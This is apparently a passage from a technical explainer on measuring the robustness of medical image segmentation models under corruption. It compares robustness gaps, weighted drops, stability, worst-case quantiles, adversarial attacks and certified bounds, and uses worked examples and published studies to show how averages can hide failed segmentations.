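The weighted mean gives 37 per cent of the weight to the clean score and only 5 per cent to level 5. The weighted drop gives 38 per cent to level 1 and 8 per cent to level 5, whereas an ordinary average gives 20 per cent to each level.

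With the weights, A now looks more robust than B, with a drop of 0.115 compared with 0.130, because its breakdown at levels 4 and 5 counts for less. With α = 1 the formula becomes the ordinary gap, and B looks more robust again. The order changes at an α of about 0.73. Boone and colleagues had no data on how often each level occurs in hospitals, so α = 2/3 is a convention.

They apply the same weights to the standard deviation of the patients' Dice scores, which measures how much the scores vary between patients. One version is the weighted average of the standard deviation over levels 0 to 5, and the other is the weighted average of its rise above the clean value over levels 1 to 5. Suppose A's standard deviation is 0.05 on clean scans and 0.05, 0.06, 0.10, 0.30 and 0.28 at levels 1 to 5, while B's rises from 0.08 on clean scans by 0.01 per level to 0.13. A then has a lower weighted standard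 deviation than B (0.086 versus 0.094) but a larger weighted rise (0.057 versus 0.022).

| Measure | Model A | Model B | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean corrupted score | 0.67 | 0.64 | A |
| Robustness gap | 0.23 | 0.16 | B |
| Drop at level 3 | 0.06 | 0.16 | A |
| Drop at level 5 | 0.66 | 0.24 | B |
| Relative drop | 25.6% | 20.0% | B |
| Corruption error | 0.55 | 0.60 | A |
| Relative corruption error | 1.15 | 0.80 | B |
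| Weighted mean | 0.827 | 0.718 | A |
| Weighted drop | 0.115 | 0.130 | A |
| Weighted standard deviation | 0.086 | 0.094 | A |
| Weighted rise in standard deviation | 0.057 | 0.022 | B |

The standard deviation can be low because segmentation fails for every patient, and it is zero if every mask is empty. Under noise, Boone and colleagues' U-Net had a weighted drop of 0.38 for the hippocampus and 0.52 for the ventricles, but the standard deviation rose by 0.19 for the hippocampus and only 0.08 for the ventricles. One likely reason is that noise ruined the ventricle masks in most patients, which made their scores similar again.

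Discounting severe levels is the wrong choice for a test of severe corruption because it gives the least weight to the conditions under study, though it makes sense for estimating typical performance. Between noise levels 1 and 2, the U-Net's mean Dice fell by at least half for all three structures, and HD95 rose tenfold. On one example slice, the model marked no white-matter lesions above level 2, although Boone and colleagues report that a trained reader can outline such lesions even at level 5. The images at the levels with the smallest weights therefore still contained enough information to do the task.

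The choice of corruption types also affects the calculated gap. The weighted drop for the hippocampus averages 0.13 across all 11 transformations, including 0.38 for noise and 0.01 for elastic deformation. The average rises to 0.15 when the two transformations that only move or deform the anatomy are excluded.

### A small gap can belong to a poor model

A model that scores 0.40 on every image, clean or corrupted, has a gap, relative drop, relative corruption error and weighted drop of zero. By these measures it is perfectly robust, even though its masks are useless. The problem is visible only in measures that keep the absolute score. The model's weighted mean is 0.40, and its corruption error in the example is 1.00, no better than the reference.

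Milder versions of this occur in published results. Kang and colleagues also tested their networks on AbdomenCT-1K, a CT dataset they had not used for training. nnU-Net scored 0.923 on clean scans and 0.633 on corrupted ones. A network trained with extra changes in brightness and contrast scored 0.865 and 0.620. It was worse on both kinds of scan, but its gap was smaller (0.244 against 0.290). Its relative drop was also smaller, so dividing the gap by the clean score does not solve the problem.

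Cui and colleagues' results for MedSAM on endoscopy images show the same pattern. They compared full retraining with LoRA, which trains only small matrices added to the network. Under general corruptions, the LoRA version's IoU fell by 0.030, from 0.795 to 0.765, while the fully retrained version's fell by 0.046, from 0.862 to 0.816. The LoRA version lost less but still scored lower on the corrupted images, as it did with MedSAM on skin and brain images. Averaged over all datasets and both models, though, LoRA had the larger drop.

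The problem also affects boundary distances. Bai and Liu (2026), in *Stage-Aware Swin-Enhanced nnU-Net v2 for Robust Polyp Segmentation*, added an attention block, which lets distant parts of an image influence each other, at different depths of nnU-Net. They tested the networks on 100 endoscopy images with six corruption types and subtracted the clean HD95 from the degraded one. These are the averages at moderate severity:

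| Network | Clean Dice | Degraded Dice | Dice drop | Clean HD95 | Degraded HD95 | HD95 rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nnU-Net | 0.884 | 0.877 | 0.007 | 43.2 | 47.0 | 3.8 |
| Block after stage 4 | 0.877 | 0.874 | 0.004 | 51.0 | 53.2 | 2.2 |
| Block after stage 5 | 0.888 | 0.884 | 0.003 | 41.7 | 45.5 | 3.8 |

The stage-4 network had the smallest rise in HD95, but its outlines were the worst on both clean and corrupted images. The other two networks had lower HD95 values on corrupted images than the stage-4 network had on clean ones. Bai and Liu warn that the change from clean performance can mask the absolute boundary error.

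The stage-4 network's Dice drop also grew at the severe settings, averaging 0.022 over the six corruption types, almost the same as the 0.023 for plain nnU-Net. Under the strongest JPEG compression, it lost 0.056, compared with 0.034 for nnU-Net. Bai and Liu trained each network only once, so differences of a few thousandths of Dice could be chance. All these drops are smaller than the effect of a new dataset. On endoscopy images from another source, plain nnU-Net scored 0.794, 0.090 below its clean score.

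A drop in Dice also combines two kinds of error. Under moderate overexposure, the stage-5 network marked less healthy tissue as polyp than nnU-Net did, but it found a smaller share of the polyp pixels (0.903, compared with 0.919). A doctor looking for polyps might prefer nnU-Net, despite its lower Dice score.

The gap in HD95 can also look small because the average leaves out the worst cases. Boone and colleagues exclude empty masks from their HD95 averages and report how many there were. In their hippocampus test, 7.4 per cent of the U-Net's masks were empty, compared with 0.3 per cent for UNETR, a network with an attention-based encoder. The weighted mean HD95 was 3.0 mm for the U-Net and 2.3 mm for UNETR, a difference that understates how much worse the U-Net did because it excludes the empty masks.

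### Stability is not accuracy

All the measures so far compare the model's masks with an expert's reference. Stability instead compares the model's mask for the corrupted scan with its own mask for the clean one:

Stability = Dice( S(I), S(T(I)) )

S is the segmentation model, I is the clean scan, and T is the corruption. A value of 1 means that the corruption did not change the mask. The calculation does not require expert outlines, so a hospital could measure stability on its own unlabelled scans.

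Mielcarz, Klaaby and Mehdipour Ghazi (2026), in *Do 3D Medical Foundation Models See Through MRI Artifacts?*, used this measure on brain scans of 95 patients with gliomas from six centres in Nigeria. They applied seven types of artefact at five settings each, then segmented the clean and corrupted scans with TumorSynth, an existing model that labels 17 healthy tissues and the tumour. Ghosting changed the masks most, with an average stability of 0.79 at the mildest setting and 0.69 at the strongest. It caused TumorSynth to mark implausible regions outside the main anatomy. Rician noise came second, followed by spikes in k-space, which produce stripes across the image. Blur, uneven brightness, changes in contrast and ringing at sharp edges had less effect. The researchers chose the settings by eye, so the order might differ with other settings.

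Their study mainly examined five other pretrained networks that convert a brain scan into a list of numbers for later tasks. It measured how well the similarities between patients' scans survived corruption. The results only partly matched TumorSynth's stability. Ghosting, the worst artefact for TumorSynth, had little effect on three of the five networks. K-space spikes strongly disturbed several of the networks but did only moderate harm to TumorSynth's masks. None of the five supplies features to TumorSynth, so the comparison can't establish whether a stable internal representation leads to a stable mask.

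Mielcarz and colleagues state that their Dice values measure stability, not accuracy. If a model marks the same half of a liver on the clean and corrupted scans, its stability is 1 but its accuracy is 0.67 on both. Stability can also fall when accuracy doesn't change. If a liver covers 100 voxels and the model misses 20 on the left in the clean scan and 20 on the right in the corrupted one, both masks score 0.89 against the reference, so the gap is zero. But the masks share only 60 voxels, so the stability is 0.75. The Nigerian scans had more noise and artefacts than comparable Western ones even before corruption, so TumorSynth's "clean" masks may already contain errors, and a change in the mask may correct them.

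Hendrycks and Dietterich found a similar split in image classifiers. Besides ImageNet-C, they built sequences of slightly altered photographs and counted how often a network's prediction changed from one frame to the next. ResNet-18's prediction changed 15.6 per cent of the time when the image gradually changed size. Adding batch normalisation, a step that rescales the signals inside a network, to the classifier VGG-19 made it more accurate on corrupted photographs but less stable on these sequences.

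## What does "worst case" mean, and how is it calculated?

A worst-case score is the lowest score a model gets over a stated set of conditions. Some papers also report this score because a model can have a small robustness gap even when some of its segmentations fail completely. The set may contain corruption types, patients, hospitals or all possible small changes to the pixels, and the same model can score 0.60 with one set and 0.10 with another.

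### Three patients and three corruptions

Suppose a model segments the scans of three patients under three corruptions, with these Dice scores:

| | Noise | Motion | Metal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient 1 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.10 |
| Patient 2 | 0.88 | 0.15 | 0.86 |
| Patient 3 | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.84 |

The overall mean is 0.63. Let D(i, c) be the score of patient i under corruption c, and N the number of patients. The mildest worst-case definition averages over the patients first and then picks the lowest average:

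Lowest corruption mean = min_c [ (1/N) Σ_i D(i, c) ]

The averages are 0.66 for noise, 0.63 for motion and 0.60 for metal, so the worst-case score is the lowest of these, 0.60. Metal is the most harmful corruption by this measure, but none of the nine segmentations scored close to 0.60.

Researchers can also average the scores within each hospital, scanner type or patient group and report the lowest average. If patients 1 and 2 come from one hospital and patient 3 from another, the hospital averages are 0.62 and 0.65, so the worst case is 0.62. When there are many hospitals with few patients each, the lowest average is partly due to chance, because a few difficult patients can sharply lower a small group's average.

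Taking each patient's minimum first and averaging afterwards gives a much lower number:

Mean of patient minima = (1/N) Σ_i [ min_c D(i, c) ]

In this example, the mean of the patients' minimum scores is (0.10 + 0.15 + 0.20)/3, or 0.15. This mean can never exceed the lowest mean score for a single corruption, because a patient's minimum is never higher than that patient's score under any corruption. The two are equal only if one corruption is the worst for every patient.

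The lowest score in the table is 0.10. No other summary of the nine scores can be lower, but it depends entirely on one segmentation, so a mistake in one reference mask could produce it. Wang, Berman and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Evaluation Metrics for Semantic Segmentation*, trained 15 networks on 12 sets of photographs and aerial images. They recommend checking images on which many networks do badly, and found labelling errors in the datasets.

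### Quantiles and tail means

A lower quantile depends less on a single image than the minimum does. For example, 5% of the segmentations score at or below the 5% quantile. Nine scores are too few to estimate that quantile, but their one-third quantile is 0.20, since three of the nine are at or below 0.20. A quantile does not depend on how low the scores below it are. The one-third quantile would still be 0.20 if the scores of 0.10 and 0.15 were both zero.

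The tail mean, which finance calls conditional value at risk, does count them. Wang and colleagues apply it to segmentation by sorting the n scores from lowest to highest and averaging the first k:

Tail mean = (1/k) Σ_{j=1..k} D_(j), where k = max(1, ⌊n·q⌋)

For the worst third of the example, q is 1/3, k is 3 and the tail mean is 0.15. The tail mean always lies between the minimum and the quantile. With fewer than 200 scores, the "worst 1 per cent" is a single image, so on a typical medical test set the tail mean of the worst 1 per cent equals the minimum.

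An extreme tail can also be so hard that good and bad models score the same on it. Wang and colleagues found that the average IoU of 15 networks on the PASCAL Context photographs ranged from 46 to 60 per cent, but every network scored zero on the worst 1 per cent. Less extreme tails are more informative. *RankSEG-RMA* (2025), which tests a different way of turning a network's probabilities into a mask, reports the mean IoU of the worst 5 and 10 per cent of images. The new rule improved these scores on all the datasets, and on one difficult kidney scan it found a small region that the usual rule missed.

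Quantiles and tail means of pooled scores don't show whether the failures belong to one patient or to many. Suppose the same nine scores are arranged differently, so that patient 1 has all three failures:

| | Noise | Motion | Metal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient 1 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Patient 2 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| Patient 3 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.84 |

| Measure | First table | Second table |
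|---|---|---|
| Overall mean | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Lowest corruption mean | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Lowest patient mean | 0.62 | 0.15 |
| Mean of patient minima | 0.15 | 0.60 |
| One-third quantile | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Mean of the worst third | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Single lowest score | 0.10 | 0.10 |

In the first table, every patient is at risk from one particular corruption. In the second, two patients are safe under all three corruptions and one is safe under none. Only the two measures that treat each patient separately differ between the tables, and one rises while the other falls, so a test should report both.

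### An ambiguous score in print

Kang and colleagues define worst-case Dice in two incompatible ways. Their formula is a minimum over corruption types, but they describe the test as taking each patient's lowest Dice over all 65 combinations of type and severity, then averaging these minima over patients.

The network trained with the proposed method has a reported worst case of 0.439 on the five-organ dataset. Its lowest average for any corruption type is 0.649, under Rician-like noise, so the reported worst case can't be the minimum of the type averages. On AbdomenCT-1K, the reported worst case is 0.382 and the lowest type average is 0.642.

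The reported scores suggest a third definition, the lowest average over all patients at any one of the 65 settings. Kang and colleagues also report a worst case for each organ, which on AbdomenCT-1K is 0.582 for the liver and 0.181 for the spleen. The average of these two scores is 0.382, the same as the overall worst case. Under the third definition, the two values match whenever the same setting is worst for both organs. If the worst case used each patient's lowest score instead, they would match only if the liver and spleen scored lowest at the same setting in practically every patient, which is unlikely.

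If 0.439 is the mean of each patient's lowest Dice across settings, patients keep an average Dice of 0.439 even at their own worst settings. If it is the lowest of the per-setting averages, the mean of the patients' lowest scores is at most 0.439 and could be far lower. The ambiguity matters less for plain nnU-Net, whose worst case on the five-organ dataset is 0.001. Under either definition, segmentation fails almost completely for nearly every patient in at least one setting.

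### Why longer tests give lower minima

Adding a condition to a test can only lower a minimum or leave it unchanged. In the first table, the mean of patient minima for the same model is 0.66 when the test includes only noise, 0.40 with noise and motion, and 0.15 with all three corruptions.

The effect can be large even if failures are rare. Suppose each condition makes a model fail on 1 per cent of patients, independently of the other conditions. With k conditions, the share of patients with at least one failure is 1 − 0.99^k, which is 5 per cent for 5 conditions and 48 per cent for 65. Real failures tend to cluster in the same difficult patients, so the share probably rises more slowly. Repeating a test with new random noise also lowers the minimum, because each repeat is another chance to fail.

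The minima of two benchmarks therefore can't be compared. The same model could easily have a lower minimum on Cui and colleagues' 40 types of damage than on Kang and colleagues' 13.

Pooled quantiles and tail means have the opposite weakness, because adding easy conditions can raise them. Adding a fourth, harmless corruption to the first table, with every patient scoring 0.90 under it, raises the mean of the worst third from 0.15 to 0.32 and the one-third quantile from 0.20 to 0.84.

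### Ranking by the bottom 5 per cent

The 2019 ROBUST-MIS challenge used a lower quantile to rank models that segment surgical instruments in videos of keyhole surgery. *Robust Medical Instrument Segmentation Challenge 2019* (Roß, Reinke and colleagues, 2020) describes 10,040 labelled frames from 30 bowel operations in Heidelberg. The teams trained their models on 5,983 frames from two types of operation. The final rankings used 2,880 frames from ten operations of a third type, which the organisers did not reveal beforehand. The blood, smoke, reflections and blur in these frames came from real surgery.

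The organisers made two rankings. For robustness, they took the 5% quantile of each model's Dice scores and counted missing results as zero. For accuracy, they did not rank by the mean. They compared every pair of models frame by frame with a Wilcoxon test, and a model's rank depended on how many of these tests it won. These are the results for the task of marking all instrument pixels:

| Team | Accuracy rank | 5% quantile of Dice | Robustness rank |
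|---|---|---|---|
| fisensee | 1 | 0.34 | 4 |
| haoyun | 2 | 0.52 | 1 |
| CASIA_SRL | 3 | 0.50 | 2 |
| Uniandes | 4 | 0.28 | 5 |
| caresyntax | 5 | 0.00 | 7 |
| SQUASH | 6 | 0.22 | 6 |
| www | 7 | 0.49 | 3 |
| Djh | 8 | 0.00 | 7 |
| VIE | 9 | 0.00 | 7 |
| NCT | 10 | 0.00 | 7 |

The fisensee entry, a group of eight U-Nets from developers of nnU-Net, beat every other model in the pairwise tests but came fourth for robustness. A ranking by mean Dice score would have put haoyun, the robustness winner, narrowly ahead of fisensee, by 0.89 to 0.88. Fisensee was probably slightly better on most frames and much worse on a few. A Wilcoxon test uses the ranks of the differences, which limits the influence of a few very large losses.

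Four models had a quantile of zero, meaning that in at least one frame in twenty they missed the instruments entirely or marked only wrong pixels. Wilms, Gerlach and colleagues (2022), in *Segmenting Medical Instruments in Minimally Invasive Surgeries using AttentionMask*, point out that a model can score zero without missing every instrument. The score also doesn't distinguish between the four models, although their accuracy ranks range from fifth to tenth.

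In a harder task, where models had to outline each instrument separately, fisensee again came first for accuracy but only fifth of seven for robustness, and the best quantile was 0.31. Ángeles-Cerón, Ochoa-Ruiz and colleagues later raised the best quantile to 0.447 in *Real-time Instance Segmentation of Surgical Instruments using Attention and Multi-scale Feature Fusion* (2021), using a network whose unmodified version had scored zero. Most of the versions they tried had similar medians, so much of this progress would not have been visible from the median alone.

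Wilms and colleagues obtained a quantile of only 0.14 on this task, but it rose to 0.52 when they used the reference masks to pick the best of the model's candidate outlines. Many of the worst frames therefore had a usable outline among the candidates, but the model selected a worse one.

A quantile ranking is less certain than a ranking based on all the frames. When Roß and colleagues resampled the test frames 1,000 times, the robustness ranking changed more than the accuracy ranking, probably because the 5% quantile depends on few frames. Frames from the same operation also resemble each other, and with only ten operations, the worst 5% may come largely from one or two patients.

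The organisers also studied the 100 worst cases. Small, transparent, overlapping and moving instruments caused the most trouble, while blood and reflections caused little. Their report contradicts itself on smoke, which it lists both as a cause of poor results and as something the best models handled well.

### Searching for the worst case

A fixed list of settings can miss the most harmful one. If a model fails when the patient moves diagonally, a test with only horizontal and vertical motion will not reveal it. In an active search, a program varies the settings θ of a corruption T within an allowed range Θ and looks for the lowest score:

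min_{θ∈Θ} Dice( S(T_θ(I)), reference )

S is the model and I is the clean scan. The search may miss a worse case, so its result is an upper bound on the true minimum. This means the search can prove that a model fails but not that it is safe.

Adversarial attacks search over changes to every pixel instead of a few settings. The limit on each pixel's change is often written as a fraction of 255, the number of steps from black to white in an ordinary digital image, so 8/255 is about 3 per cent of the range. The standard attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), calculates which change to each pixel would harm the segmentation most, takes a small step in that direction, and repeats.

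In *Towards Robust General Medical Image Segmentation*, Daza, Pérez and Arbeláez (2021) ran four attacks on CT and MRI scans from ten segmentation tasks, with perturbation limits from 5/255 to 16/255, and kept the lowest result for each scan. An attack counted as successful if it pushed the Dice score below half of the clean average for that task. On a liver scan at 8/255, nnU-Net's outlines broke into pieces and the tumour vanished from the mask.

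The result depended heavily on the search method. Averaged across all attack strengths, the same network's Dice was about 0.48 under ordinary PGD and 0.30 under an improved version. Another of the four attacks found no harmful changes on models that the others broke easily. Daza and colleagues suspect that this attack's method does not suit segmentation, so a model may withstand an attack only because the attack is poor.

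Random noise rarely exposes these weak points. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Volumetric Medical Segmentation Models* (Malik, Saeed and colleagues, 2024) tested six networks on four CT and MRI datasets. Gaussian noise lowered the average Dice by only 0.007 to 0.023, depending on the dataset, while PGD at 8/255 lowered it by 0.39 to 0.62. The noise must have been mild, since stronger Gaussian noise did severe damage in the test by Kang and colleagues.

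Some attacks also work mainly on the network they were computed for. On abdominal CT scans, the changes that PGD computed for a U-Net lowered that network's Dice by 0.44, but lowered the Dice of the other five networks by only 0.013 on average. A heavily streaked scan, by contrast, is difficult for any model. However, an attack on the image's frequencies affected all six networks, and reduced Dice by 0.56 for the U-Net and by 0.43 on average for the other five.

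### Proved lower bounds

A certified bound approaches the true minimum from below. It is a score that the model is guaranteed to reach under every change up to a certain size, including changes that no search has tried. The usual method for segmentation is randomised smoothing, which *Scalable Certified Segmentation via Randomized Smoothing* (2021) adapted from image classification. A program adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of an image, runs the model on each copy, and gives each pixel its most frequent label. If that label has a probability of at least p under the noise, it can't change as long as the total change to the image is smaller than:

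R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, and Φ⁻¹(0.75) is 0.67. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.75, R is therefore 0.34. The total change is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. The program estimates p from a limited number of copies, so the guarantee holds with high confidence rather than certainty. If too few copies give a pixel the same label, the program leaves it unlabeled.

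In *Certification of Deep Learning Models for Medical Image Segmentation* (2023), Laousy, Araujo and colleagues applied the method to chest X-rays, skin photographs and images of the colon. They used 100 noisy copies of each image and removed the noise with a second network before segmentation. With their most robust model and R = 0.67, the certified Dice on one X-ray dataset was 0.90 for the lungs and 0.87 for the heart, but only 0.28 for the collarbones. On the clean images, the same model scored 0.97, 0.94 and 0.93. Scores drop most for thin structures, probably because removing the noise also removes fine detail.

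The certified Dice leaves out unlabelled pixels. If an organ covers 100 pixels, and the program certifies 60 correctly and leaves 40 unlabelled, the certified Dice can be 1. If those 40 pixels count as missed, it is 0.75. A certified score should therefore be reported with the share of unlabelled pixels. The method in *Adaptive Hierarchical Certification for Segmentation using Randomized Smoothing* (2024) reduces this problem by giving uncertain pixels a broader label where it can.

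The changes these guarantees cover are also tiny. The X-rays measured 512 × 512 pixels, so the certified limit, a total change of 0.67, alters each pixel by 0.0013 if spread evenly over the image, about a third of one grey level. Gaussian noise at Kang and colleagues' mildest test level, 0.05, produces a total change of about 26 on an image of that size, nearly 40 times the limit. A bias field or a metal streak can exceed the limit just as easily.

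The experiments offer some indirect evidence about heavier noise. At R = 0.67, Laousy and colleagues used noise with σ = 1, and a pixel kept its label only if it got the same label in most of the noisy copies. The lungs and heart therefore remained largely recognisable under very strong Gaussian noise, at least after the second network had cleaned the image. This evidence doesn't extend to motion or metal artefacts, which have a different structure.

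Newer methods aim for less restrictive guarantees. In *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space*, Hashemi, Sasaki and colleagues (2025) use conformal inference, which calculates a bound from the model's behaviour on a sample of cases and assumes that future cases come from the same source. They tested it on lung images, retinal images and street scenes, and obtained tighter bounds than earlier methods. Such a bound would apply to severe corruption in hospitals only if the sample contained changes like those that scanners and patients produce.

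## Why can a good average hide failed segmentations?

A mean Dice score of 0.84 on corrupted scans sounds respectable. It could come from a test in which every patient scored exactly 0.84. It could also come from a test in which 95 per cent of patients scored 0.88 and the other 5 per cent scored 0.08:

0.95 × 0.88 + 0.05 × 0.08 = 0.84

In the second test, the segmentation fails for one patient in twenty. At that rate, a hospital processing 2,000 such scans a year would get about 100 useless masks. The robustness gap doesn't distinguish the two tests either, because if the clean score was 0.88, the gap is 0.04 in both.

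More generally, if a share p of the patients have failed segmentations with an average score of b, and the rest average g, then:

Mean = (1 − p) · g + p · b

The mean alone can't determine p, but it limits how large p can be. If no patient can score above 0.95, a mean of 0.84 allows at most 13 per cent of patients to score 0.10 or less. A mean of 0.610 allows up to 40 per cent. That was nnU-Net's mean score on corrupted images in Kang and colleagues' five-organ test, where the worst-case score was 0.001.

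The median and standard deviation don't reliably reveal failures either. The median in the second test is 0.88, which is higher than in the first, and it would stay there until nearly half the patients had failed. The standard deviation is zero in the first test and 0.17 in the second, but a similar value can occur without any failures. If half the patients score 0.68 and half score 1.00, the mean is again 0.84 and the standard deviation is 0.16. A count of the patients below a stated score would show how many segmentations failed, but robustness papers often leave it out.

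### Every scan has its own noise limit

A study of multiple sclerosis shows how an average over patients can misrepresent all of them. In *Deep Learning Framework for Automated MRI Planimetry in Multiple Sclerosis*, Mangesius, Schiefeneder and colleagues (2026) trained U-Nets to outline two parts of the brainstem, the midbrain and the pons, on the MRI slice that divides the brain into left and right halves. The areas and diameters of these structures indicate how much tissue a patient has lost. They trained the networks on 136 scans of 56 patients. On 54 scans of 22 other patients, the mean Dice was 0.941 for the midbrain and 0.966 for the pons, and the lowest single score was 0.892.

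The researchers then added Gaussian or Rician noise at different signal-to-noise ratios (lower means noisier). They counted an empty mask as a failure. Average performance held up under moderate noise and began to decline below a ratio of 15. Each individual scan, however, segmented well up to a certain noise level and failed completely beyond it, and this level varied from scan to scan.

The mean score therefore falls gradually as the signal-to-noise ratio drops, even though hardly any individual scan's score does. Suppose ten scans each score 0.95 until they reach their own limit and 0 after that, and their limits are signal-to-noise ratios of 15, 14, 13 and so on down to 6. At a ratio of 12.5, three scans have failed and the mean is 0.67. At 9.5, six have failed and the mean is 0.38. Seven of the scans at 12.5 have excellent outlines and three have none, but someone who saw only the mean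 curve might conclude that the outlines were mediocre. In a case like this, the mean is the fraction of scans that haven't failed, multiplied by 0.95.

The sharp limit may partly come from the threshold that turns the network's pixel scores into a mask. If noise lowers all the scores together, the whole structure can drop below the threshold almost at once. This is a guess, since the experiment did not examine the cause.

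Mangesius and colleagues give ratios of 20 to 50 as the typical clinical range, which leaves ordinary scans some margin above 15. But the average starts to fall noticeably at 15, and the least tolerant scans may have failed at higher ratios without visibly lowering the curve, because one empty mask in a test of 54 scans lowers the mean by less than 0.02. The failure count also covers only empty masks, so it excludes any mask that outlines the wrong tissue.

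### Nineteen corruption types in one number

Most benchmarks then average over corruption types, which can make severe corruption look almost harmless. Cui and colleagues tested two medical versions of SAM, MedSAM and SAM-Med2D, on skin photographs, endoscopy images, brain MRI and eye images, where the models outlined the optic disc and optic cup. They applied 19 types of corruption at five severity levels and compared several ways of adapting the models to each dataset. The mean drop in IoU was 0.025 with full retraining, 0.029 when they trained only the encoder or only the decoder, and 0.048 with LoRA.

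A mean drop of 0.02 to 0.05 can hide a much larger drop on one type of corruption. If 18 corruption types each lowered the score by 0.005 and the nineteenth lowered it by 0.40, the mean drop would be 0.026, practically the same as the result for full retraining. The real losses are probably less uneven, but the published breakdown still shows large differences that the averages hide. For LoRA, the mean drop rose from 0.028 at low severity to 0.065 at high severity. With SAM-Med2D, LoRA lost 0.106 on skin photographs under general corruptions such as noise and blur, 0.109 on the optic disc under medical corruptions, and only 0.001 on the optic cup under general corruptions.

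The finding that LoRA loses nearly twice as much as full retraining combines different results from two models. Under general corruptions, SAM-Med2D lost 0.051 with LoRA and 0.019 with full retraining, while MedSAM lost 0.025 and 0.021. For a hospital that uses MedSAM, the choice between LoRA and full retraining affects this measure much less than the combined figure suggests.

An average over corruption types can also hide the type that matters most to a particular user. Nine of the fifteen most damaging types were medical. Of the medical types, Cui and colleagues single out motion artefacts in eye scans and reflections of light. Pixelation was the worst of the general types. Reflections are common in endoscopy, so a doctor who performs it would care far more about that result than about the mean.

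All these figures are also averages over images. On the optic disc, SAM-Med2D with LoRA had a clean IoU of 0.844. A drop of 0.109 could mean that every outline became a little worse, or that about one disc in eight was missed entirely and the rest were segmented as well as before. Complete misses were probably uncommon, because both models receive prompts that mark the structure's location.

### Large organs and small lesions

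The same corruption can spare one structure and ruin another. Boone and colleagues compared two anatomical structures, the hippocampus and the ventricles, with white-matter lesions, which vary in size, shape and position from patient to patient. Their test sets contained 52, 132 and 159 scans. Averaged over all 11 transformations, the U-Net's weighted Dice drop was 0.13 for both anatomical structures and 0.19 for the lesions. This already suggests that lesions are harder, but the difference is much larger for some transformations:

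| Transformation | Hippocampus | Ventricles | Lesions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrast compression | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| Ghosting | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.29 |
| Noise | 0.38 | 0.52 | 0.47 |

Contrast compression raises each brightness value between 0 and 1 to a power below 1. At the strongest setting, a power of 0.3, the difference between values of 0.8 and 0.9 shrinks from 0.1 to 0.03, while the difference between 0.1 and 0.2 grows slightly. The lesions appear bright on the type of MRI used to find them, so they fade into the surrounding tissue. The ventricles remain distinct because they appear dark on the type used to find them. The mean drop over the three structures is 0.10, which is larger than the drop for the ventricles and less than half the drop for the lesions.

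Noise is an exception to this pattern because it did the most damage to the ventricles, the easiest of the three structures to segment on clean scans. A developer therefore can't test one difficult structure and assume that easier ones will do at least as well.

Ghosting also copies the bright outline of the skull into the brain, where the U-Net sometimes marked it as lesions next to the ventricles. Under smoothing, the U-Net marked parts of the real skull as lesions and the sinuses as ventricles. If a mask misses some real lesions and includes false ones, the total lesion volume can look normal, and comparing average volumes might not reveal the errors.

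Boone and colleagues also compared the U-Net with UNETR, whose attention-based encoder is known as a transformer. The weighted means below combine clean and corrupted scans, and the last column gives the share of empty masks over all the test sets:

| Structure | Network | Clean Dice | Weighted mean Dice | Empty masks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hippocampus | U-Net | 0.86 | 0.79 | 7.4% |
| Hippocampus | UNETR | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.3% |
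| Ventricles | U-Net | 0.96 | 0.88 | 7.8% |
| Ventricles | UNETR | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.9% |
| Lesions | U-Net | 0.86 | 0.74 | 6.1% |
| Lesions | UNETR | 0.86 | 0.76 | 1.7% |

UNETR's weighted mean Dice is only 0.02 or 0.03 higher than the U-Net's, but UNETR produces far fewer empty masks, about a twenty-fifth as many for the hippocampus. The weighted mean hides some of this difference because it gives less weight to the severe levels, where most of the empty masks probably occur. Averaging over transformations hides more of the difference. When the researchers blurred the ventricle scans, UNETR's mean Dice stayed above 0.50 at every level, while the U-Net's fell below 0.50 at level 3 and reached 0.04 at level 5.

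They suggest that the difference comes from how many voxels each network's first layer sums over. The U-Net sums over blocks of 27 voxels, so noise in a few of them can change the result substantially. UNETR sums over 4,096 voxels, and random errors partly cancel in a longer sum. This explanation fits noise better than blur, because blur does not average out in this way. For blur, UNETR's use of distant context may matter more.

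Context made a clear difference in another experiment, where they trained U-Nets on blocks of different sizes. On one patient's clean scan, a network trained on blocks 96 mm wide scored 0.96 for the ventricles and one trained on 32 mm blocks scored 0.93. After simulated motion at level 2, which was hardly noticeable by eye, the 96 mm network scored 0.88 and the 32 mm network scored 0.46. Over all patients and levels, the 32 mm network's weighted drop under this kind of motion was 0.22, less than half of its 0.47 drop on this patient's scan.

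In cancer treatment, the structure that a segmentation misses may be the most important one. *Assessing the robustness and clinical evaluation of a deep−learning segmentation model* examined a network that outlines head and neck tumours on combined CT and PET scans. PET shows where tissue takes up a radioactive tracer. The researchers trained the network on scans from 474 patients and tested it on scans from 50 others. They applied six artefacts at three strengths to the CT and PET images separately, making 36 damaged versions of each test patient's scan.

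Blur, ghosting and motion lowered the median Dice by less than 0.05. Spike noise and bias fields did the most harm, especially to the outlines of cancerous lymph nodes, which they sometimes erased or broke into small islands. They affected the primary tumour less. The doctors' usability ratings showed the same pattern, but the ratings of damaged scans cover only 18 cases, which the researchers picked from the three most harmful artefacts. Spike noise and bias fields are typical of MRI, so this experiment is weak evidence of how often such failures would occur on CT and PET scans in practice.

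Motion caused only a small median drop in score, but severe motion in the PET image created false bright spots in the neck that resembled cancerous nodes. Even without corruption, the study's headline medians, 0.766 for the primary tumour and 0.698 for the nodes, hide failures. The means are lower, 0.678 and 0.614, partly because the network completely missed the primary tumour in four of the 50 patients and the nodes in five.

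How researchers combine structures also affects the score. Suppose a primary tumour covers 9,000 voxels and a cancerous node covers 1,000. The model marks 9,000 voxels, 7,200 of them inside the primary tumour, and misses the node. The Dice score is 0.80 for the primary tumour and 0 for the node, so the mean over the two structures is 0.40. If the researchers treat all cancerous tissue as one structure, the score is 2 × 7,200 / (9,000 + 10,000), or 0.76. That is only 0.04 below the score for the primary tumour alone, although a radiotherapy plan based on this mask could leave the node untreated unless a doctor notices.

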